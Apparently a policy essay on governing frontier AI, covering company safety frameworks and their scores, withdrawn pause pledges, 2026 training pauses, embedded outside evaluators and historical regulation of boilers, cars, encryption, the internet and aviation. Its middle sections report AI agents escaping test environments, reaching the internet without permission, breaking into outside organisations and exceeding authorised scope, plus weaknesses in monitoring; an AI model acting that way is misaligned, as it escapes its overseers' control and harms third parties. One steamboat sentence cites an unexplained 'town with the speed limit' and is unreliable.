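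The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the company's leadership can overrule the advisory group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing. When California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they also obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

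Other companies are less clear about who decides. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the research nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

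A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for responsibility and oversight, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. They could appoint a senior risk officer or give internal auditors a defined role, as firms in other dangerous industries do. Only Anthropic described a role close to a risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

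Much of the wording also leaves the companies free to decide later what to do. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from what it has written. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. A company could have an excellent internal audit team that isn't in its framework, but it would be hard to hold the company to account if it later disbanded the team.

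### Evidence on performance

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from 15 AI companies. Researchers later scored the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. A company with excellent security would also score badly if it published nothing about it, so the low figure doesn't show that the companies left their models unguarded.

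The newest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index is broader than SaferAI's study, but its overall grade mixes companies' promises with their performance. It combines the wording of safety frameworks with benchmark results, whistleblower policies, military work and positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute could not independently verify companies' claims, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence to grade the frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent on that subject.

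The grades were also limited by the public record, which did not include the most important facts. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and the Hugging Face breach happened five weeks later. Yet OpenAI led the field in risk assessment on the evidence collected. Its grade was only a C+, so it may still have been a fair comparison between companies.

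### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative.

Anthropic made the best-known change when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

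Anthropic changed the policy openly, so this was not a broken promise, but a government that had relied on the pledge would still have lost its protection. The pledge mattered most in a close race with a rival, when the company would lose a lot by pausing. Under the new condition, the pledge no longer binds the company in that situation.

Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks. A threshold set in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that could never change it would waste effort on harmless models while neglecting dangerous ones. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change improves the framework or weakens it. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, so the law can hold a company to its current promises but cannot stop it from weakening them.

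### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI became the first company since then to be publicly accused of breaking its own framework. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for such a model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

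OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the relevant documents, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

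Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy to qualify for the exemption, and it could not yet measure this well. It admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI's 2025 update had listed long-range autonomy among the abilities for which it was still developing evaluations. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

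None of this proves a violation. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has followed. SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a breach. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and tested whether it applied. A company that does all three will rarely conclude that it broke the rule. If OpenAI's account is correct, clearer wording would have helped it too.

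### Pauses and a shelved model

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work. The table lists the main cases and what is known about how each ended.

| What the company stopped | What came before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, from early August | OpenAI's tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Release to selected customers began on 3 September |
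| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for release, for two weeks in August; its largest planned training run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra tests | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, in September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still held back on 18 November |
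| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, in August | Claude models had broken into outside organisations | Training pause of several weeks; exact dates unknown |

Astra is probably the clearest case of a framework affecting a company's decisions. OpenAI paused some work because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, which is how a cautious threshold should operate when tests are uncertain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September. The company began releasing the model two days later, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. This was consistent with the framework, which calls for safeguards at the Critical level but does not ban release.

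OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company described tougher safeguards and wider monitoring, so the new rules may well be stricter. But a company's commercial reason to loosen a threshold is strongest when a model is about to cross it.

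The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. By the company's account, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that its ordinary work had missed, and used them to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training and barred the models from the live internet.

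OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had not verified its fixes for them when it announced that it was resuming training.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the longest-lasting of these restraints. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described the decision in September, and OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it was holding the model back. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. These reviews could partly fill the gap left by laws that apply mainly at release, but OpenAI can change them at any time.

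### Have the outside evaluators arrived?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. If the evaluators are free to investigate and to publish what they find, they could come closer to verifying a company's claims about its own conduct.

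Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice attracted criticism, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

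The arrangement with METR is stronger. By 15 October, six METR staff were working at Anthropic with roughly the same access as its internal risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers, and they usually cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, which may cover incidents and the company's practices.

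Those terms followed some bargaining. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, but said it kept the right to approve reports from evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator might later work for a rival. But details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

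OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company from 21 July to 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently. Even this restricted access had some value, because the evaluators found faults that OpenAI's staff had missed.

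On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend about six weeks assessing the company's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
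- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's agreements with the four evaluators provide less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the engagements are short, that the evaluators get much less access than an employee, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its promises under the White House Accord. Longer engagements may follow, including a second one with Transluce in early 2027.

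A staff dispute at OpenAI has made the limits on outside evaluators' access look worse. In October, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

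Even full access would not fix the weaknesses in the tests themselves. Both companies and evaluators acknowledged these weaknesses in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Does competition erode voluntary restraint?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that AI companies are in a "race to the bottom" because they lack incentives to put safety first. He made the argument in a *Los Angeles Times* article that Magzter carries. The underlying logic is an old one in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause, with invented scores for how well each does:

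| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |

The company scores one point more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all supported having the option to slow or pause development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each would want competitors in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Several safety frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, so one careless company could lower the standard for others. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* makes a similar point about a Chinese model whose documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without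 reporting them, but its silence strengthened the case of American companies that wanted to cut corners on safety.

The 2026 pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that no company will stop alone. OpenAI paused alone more than once. It announced its August slowdown while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

The example can explain this if continuing now scores 2 points less, because another breach would bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Continuing then scores 2 if the rival pauses and 0 if it doesn't, while pausing still scores 3 and 1. The company does better by pausing whether or not its rival does, even if it cares only about itself. On this account, OpenAI paused because the Hugging Face breach had made continuing worse for the company. Its managers may also have been sincerely worried,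 but their public conduct would look much the same either way.

The pauses were also minor sacrifices compared with those envisaged in the withdrawn pledges. Two weeks and 11 days are short interruptions for a company that keeps selling its existing models. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra. No company has yet stopped for many months while a rival overtook it, which is when restraint will fail, according to the competition argument.

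Before the breach, OpenAI's staff had let cyber evaluations continue despite warnings, or had soon restarted them. After the breach became public, warnings led to much longer stops. Publicity may have caused the change, but OpenAI had also learned more about what its agents could do, and one company's history isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Every known pause followed a public incident or a company's own finding, so the pauses do not show how companies behave when a warning stays private. A company that found a serious fault and kept training would have no pause to announce. METR's staff at Anthropic can publish such a case if they find one, but OpenAI's agreements do not assign any evaluator to look for one.

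## Has a fast-spreading general-purpose technology been governed in time before?

OpenAI's longer pauses came after a public accident. Effective responses to earlier technologies also came after accidents, usually decades later. "In time" here means that an effective rule was in force before serious harm became common. By that standard, the rules for steamboats, cars and the internet all came too late. Governments controlled encryption early, but there is no public proof that this did any good.

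Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (working paper 1992, journal version 1995) gave "general-purpose technology" its usual meaning. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and it makes research in those industries more productive. Their examples include the electric motor, which grew from under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 to over 80 per cent by 1930. Motors saved energy and let factory owners put machines wherever the work required, instead of close to a steam engine's belts and shafts.

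*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) classifies the models behind generative AI as general-purpose technologies. AI is widespread and improving quickly, but it is too early to know how much it will raise research productivity in other fields. For comparison, factories took about 30 years to reorganise around the electric motor.

Some of the historical cases fit the definition better than others. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines and the internet as examples, and DeSantis (2024) gives the car as a common example. Encryption is a narrower technique, but it spreads as software that anyone can copy, much like an open-weight model.

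### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, aboard the *Washington* in Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later, a panel in Philadelphia proposed boiler tests and a safety valve locked to prevent tampering by crews, but the state legislature ignored the proposals. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826. Other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state.

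Nobody knew for certain why boilers burst. In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and found that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also disproved a popular theory that water pumped into an overheated boiler turns explosively into steam. In 1836 the institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

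In 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed well over 100 people near Cincinnati, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required a boiler inspection every six months. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5, and the inspector certified his opinion that the boiler was sound, but the Act did not specify a test. It also made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) report in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

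In 1852, the U.S. Congress rewrote the steamboat safety law to require yearly boiler tests on passenger steamers. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, so a high-pressure boiler limited to 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. The test was fairly safe because water, unlike steam, hardly expands if the boiler splits. A boat that failed could not get the papers it needed to carry passengers. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, describes the new inspection board as a large step towards modern regulation because it could make rules, issue licences and decide cases using the best available science.

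Langlois and colleagues tested both laws against records of explosions and distance travelled on the western rivers. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. For 1853 to 1860, they projected the explosion rate from the earlier trend. Multiplying that rate by the distance people travelled gives about 130 expected explosions, compared with 48 actual ones. The difference of roughly 80 estimates H₀ − H₁, the benefit that the town with the speed limit could not observe directly.

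That estimate may overstate the law's effect. Better water gauges and pumps that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked had also spread just before 1852. The effects of these improvements cannot be fully separated statistically from those of the inspections, although the break in the trend fits 1852 better than the other years the researchers tried.

Steamboat travel had also been getting safer for decades. Explosions per mile travelled fell by 93 per cent between 1825 and 1851. But travel grew 36-fold, so explosions on these rivers rose from four to ten a year, and deaths rose from 30 to 150.

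*Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes Congress's slowness to the owners' opposition, disagreement over the causes of explosions and doubts about federal power over private property. Even the 1852 Act covered only passenger steamers, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. Factories, mills and railways also used boilers. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, but only 15 of the explosions were in the category that included steamboats, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

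### Motor cars

In September 1899 a taxi struck and killed Henry Bliss in New York, the first recorded case in the United States of a person being struck and killed by a car. Connecticut set the first state speed limits for cars in 1901. For the next six decades, governments worked mainly on drivers and roads, through licences, traffic signals and safety campaigns. They did much less to make manufacturers build cars in which people could survive a crash.

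By the 1950s, researchers knew that many people in car crashes died when they hit a rigid steering column or dashboard, and that seat belts and softer interiors would help. Manufacturers tended to blame drivers. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. The company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, Congress passed a law that let a federal agency set safety standards for new cars, and the first standards took effect in 1968.

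The effect of the 1966 law is hard to judge. National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues show that deaths per mile driven fell by two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, before there were any federal vehicle standards. The rate fell by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967, then by 39 per cent over the next decade. The timing suggests that the law helped, but the country also adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in that later decade.

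The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Later evidence has mostly supported the standards. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960. But the agency was assessing its own programme, and its total included equipment that manufacturers had fitted voluntarily.

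### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, because foreign governments could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Ordinary people had little use for encryption when the restrictions began, but the restrictions became a problem in the 1990s, when businesses wanted encryption to protect internet payments.

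American companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to find this way. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days with a network of more than 100 computers.

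The controls were also easy to evade. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The federal government investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. Meanwhile, his supporters published the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

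The policy may have let intelligence agencies read messages for several more years, but there is no public evidence for weighing that benefit, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the policy failed. It was still damaging security 15 years after the government abandoned it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

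### The internet and social media

The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers were already warning about computer security in 1976, and that Congress passed a computer fraud law in 1986. Two years later, a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of the machines within a day.

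Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 law. But his conviction did not fix the weaknesses he had exposed, because the law punished intruders and did not require anyone to build secure systems. By the time businesses and the public depended on the internet, changing its basic design had become very expensive, which was the entrenchment Collingridge had described.

Narrower rules did better. In 2003 California began requiring organisations to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal data. Other states copied the law at different times, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states with and without such laws. They estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. The benefit is modest, but it is evidence that a disclosure rule improved outcomes, and SB 53 consists mainly of disclosure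 rules.

An early law made social media harder to control later. In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post. A 1998 law restricted the collection of data from children under 13 but did little about what older users saw. By 2017, people in Myanmar were using Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya minority, and the company later admitted it had done too little to prevent this. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full only since 2024, and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s began in December 2025.

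The harms of social media are also harder to measure than those of boiler explosions. Researchers still disagree about how much social media affects teenagers' mental health, so regulators have no agreed baseline for judging a new rule.

### Recombinant DNA: restraint before an accident

Molecular biologists acted early on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms, for example by putting a virus's gene into a bacterium. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a practical way to make it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

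About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier work and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the lab.

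This was possible because few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on public grants, which the government could withdraw. The technique was also narrow enough for scientists to list the experiments that worried them. Hardly any companies had products to sell yet, so the losses from a delay were mostly scientists' time and prestige.

AI has the first of these advantages to some extent, but private investors fund its few leading developers, and the models have too many uses to list.

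The Asilomar precautions for recombinant DNA research came early, but their record doesn't show whether they worked. No known outbreak came from the research, and the authorities relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as experiments suggested less danger than scientists had feared. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or the risk without them may have been close to zero.

### What the cases have in common

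The table gives the main dates. "Effective rule" means the earliest rule in each account above with reasonably good evidence that it reduced harm.

| Technology | First serious harm | First rule | Effective rule | Years from harm to effective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816 | 1826 in Alabama; 1838 federal | 1852 | 36 |
| Motor cars, US | 1899 | 1901 in Connecticut | 1966 | 67 |
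| Encryption, US | No agreed date | Cold War export controls | None known publicly | — |
| Internet security, US | 1988 | 1986 | 2003, for identity theft after breaches | 15 |
| Social media | By 2017 | 1998, for children's data in the US | None agreed | — |
| Recombinant DNA, US | None known | 1974 moratorium; 1976 guidelines | No outcome evidence | — |

Effective rules usually followed harm that was visible and repeated, and that left society able to respond. Steamboats exploded mostly at or near docks, often in front of crowds. Between 1831 and 1838, the explosions killed three congressmen and a senator, according to Voulgaris. Encryption controls and the 1986 computer law came earlier than most, but the controls were easy to evade and the law did not fix the insecure machines.

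The rules that worked also governed particular uses of a technology. Congress regulated boilers on passenger boats and California regulated what organisations did after a data breach, rather than steam power or the internet as a whole. This made the rules easier to write and test, but it left gaps, as the 1880 boiler explosions show. Sector regulators leave a similar gap for general-purpose AI.

### Learning from accidents

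*Learning from ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) explains that manufacturers were building high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood why they failed, so for decades engineers improved them largely by learning from accidents. According to Invention & Technology, 230 steamboats blew up in the United States in the three decades after 1816.

This method fails when the first accident is very large. Suppose a country has ten boiler explosions a year, each killing ten people, and one large dam with a 1 per cent chance each year of a collapse that would kill 10,000. The boilers and the dam each kill 100 people a year on average. Over a decade, boiler inspectors can study about 100 explosions, change a rule and see whether the number falls. The dam has a 90 per cent chance of standing throughout the decade, so its inspectors will probably have no collapse to learn from and may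 decide that it is safe. The first collapse they could learn from would kill as many people as a century of boiler explosions.

Some AI accidents, including the breach of Hugging Face, resemble the boiler explosions because they are visible and society can respond to them. But small accidents help prevent a large one only if they share some of its causes. By 1865, steamboat engineers had nearly 50 years of explosions to learn from. That year the *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 passengers, set out with more than 2,400 people and a poorly repaired boiler. It exploded, and as many as 1,800 people died.

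Lessons also lose value when the technology changes quickly. Langlois and colleagues note that the standard engine on western steamboats had matured by the end of the 1830s. Engineers could therefore learn something from an explosion in 1840 that was still useful for boats in 1850. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a lesson about one model's behaviour may not apply to its successor, though a lesson about controlling access to computers may remain useful.

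### Was late regulation better?

The same history can support the opposite view, that late and piecemeal rules worked well for these technologies. Steamboats, cars and the internet all brought enormous benefits, and early rules might have blocked improvements or written mistakes into law.

After a steamboat exploded in New York harbour in 1824, members of Congress considered banning high-pressure engines. But according to Langlois and colleagues, explosions of low-pressure boilers injured more people up to 1832 than explosions of high-pressure ones. A ban would have removed the engine best suited to the western rivers and might not have saved lives. France required a metal safety device that melted if the boiler overheated, but the Franklin Institute found that steam pressure could change the metal and make the device less reliable.

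Langlois and colleagues go further, suggesting that the government may have done more for safety by funding research and spreading the results than by regulating. Private companies also contributed. An insurer founded in Hartford in 1866 inspected the boilers it covered and set high standards for them, according to Design World. The encryption controls also support the view of Langlois and colleagues, because the controls burdened lawful businesses and left a lasting weakness.

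But some of the delay is hard to defend. It made sense to find out why boilers burst before deciding how to test them. By 1836, the Franklin Institute had published enough to recommend inspections and standards, but Congress took another 16 years to pass a law that worked. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,500 people between 1839 and 1852. An earlier law that prevented only a third of those deaths would have saved about 500 people. Carmakers likewise knew how to make crashes more survivable well before the law required it.

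Waiting also makes sense only if society can withstand the harm while it learns. Society could withstand steamboat explosions, terrible as they were for the people aboard. It may be able to withstand most AI accidents, but it would not be able to withstand a pandemic that someone had started with a model's help.

### How much a few cases can prove

Four cases are too few to estimate the probability that governments will control AI in time. If the true chance of timely control were 30 per cent for each technology, and the cases were independent, control would still come late in all four 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The cases also aren't independent, because encryption and the internet developed together and American institutions shaped the response to all four.

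The historical cases aren't a random sample, because people remember technologies that caused famous disasters or led to famous laws. Bartrip (1980), in *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, cites a complaint that historians have concentrated on successful reforms and neglected failures. He studies one such failure, in which boilers on land killed many people in Britain and prompted government inquiries that never led to regular state inspection. Studying only British factories would lead to a gloomier conclusion about boiler regulation than studying American passenger boats.

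The choice of dates matters almost as much. Bommasani and colleagues cite 339 computer crimes recorded in 1974, and the internet's delay grows from 15 years to 29 if those count as the first serious harm. If the relevant technology is the steam boiler rather than the steamboat, 1852 is much too early a date for effective control in the United States.

Different cases also suggest different remedies. Bommasani and colleagues studied the internet alongside tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers hid or disputed evidence of harm, and they emphasise transparency and independent checks. The history of steamboats better supports requiring a specific test and giving inspectors the power to keep a boat in port. Bommasani and colleagues do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they caution that no two episodes of technological change are entirely parallel.

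These comparisons are most useful for explaining how control failed. An inspector without a test standard was ineffective in 1838, and an AI auditor without one would have much the same difficulty. They are much weaker as a forecast of how long governments will take to govern AI or how much damage it might do in the meantime. Stricter regimes, such as those for aviation and medicines, offer more evidence about control, but they cover products with much narrower uses than AI.

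## What made control work, or fail, in aviation, medicines, nuclear energy and banking?

People who want strict rules for AI usually point to aircraft certification, drug approval, nuclear inspection or bank supervision as a model. Each has been in use for several decades and has failed seriously at least once. They work in different ways, and each depends on conditions in its industry that may not hold for AI.

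### Aviation

Besides certification before sale, the aviation regime has two institutions that correct mistakes while aircraft are in service. One is independent accident investigation. After an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board studies the flight recorders and wreckage, works out the cause and publishes its findings. The board has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA for certifying a faulty aircraft. However, it can only make recommendations, which the FAA can reject.

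The other institution is confidential reporting of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

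Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulation explains only part of this improvement, because engines also became more reliable and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But investigators can sometimes link a remedy to a particular accident. Soon after the Virginia crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and such crashes became much rarer.

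The regime failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing another 157.

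American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, who know the design best. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the transport department's inspector general. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. Some of the FAA staff responsible for approving the aircraft and its pilot training did not know about the change.

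The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and two days after China did.

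Frontier AI developers already do much of the kind of work that the FAA delegated to Boeing, since they test their own models and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took back some of this work, and its own staff inspected each new MAX before delivery. An AI regulator without experienced staff could not take back work in this way.

### Medicines

The United States built its drug approval system in two steps. After a medicine poisoned patients in 1937, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress made the FDA's approval compulsory and required evidence from controlled studies that the drug worked.

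In a typical controlled trial, researchers give a new drug to a randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo or an older treatment to the rest. The second group's results give a good estimate of what would have happened without the new drug. No other regime discussed here measures the effects of its product so directly. But a trial doesn't measure the benefit of the law that required it.

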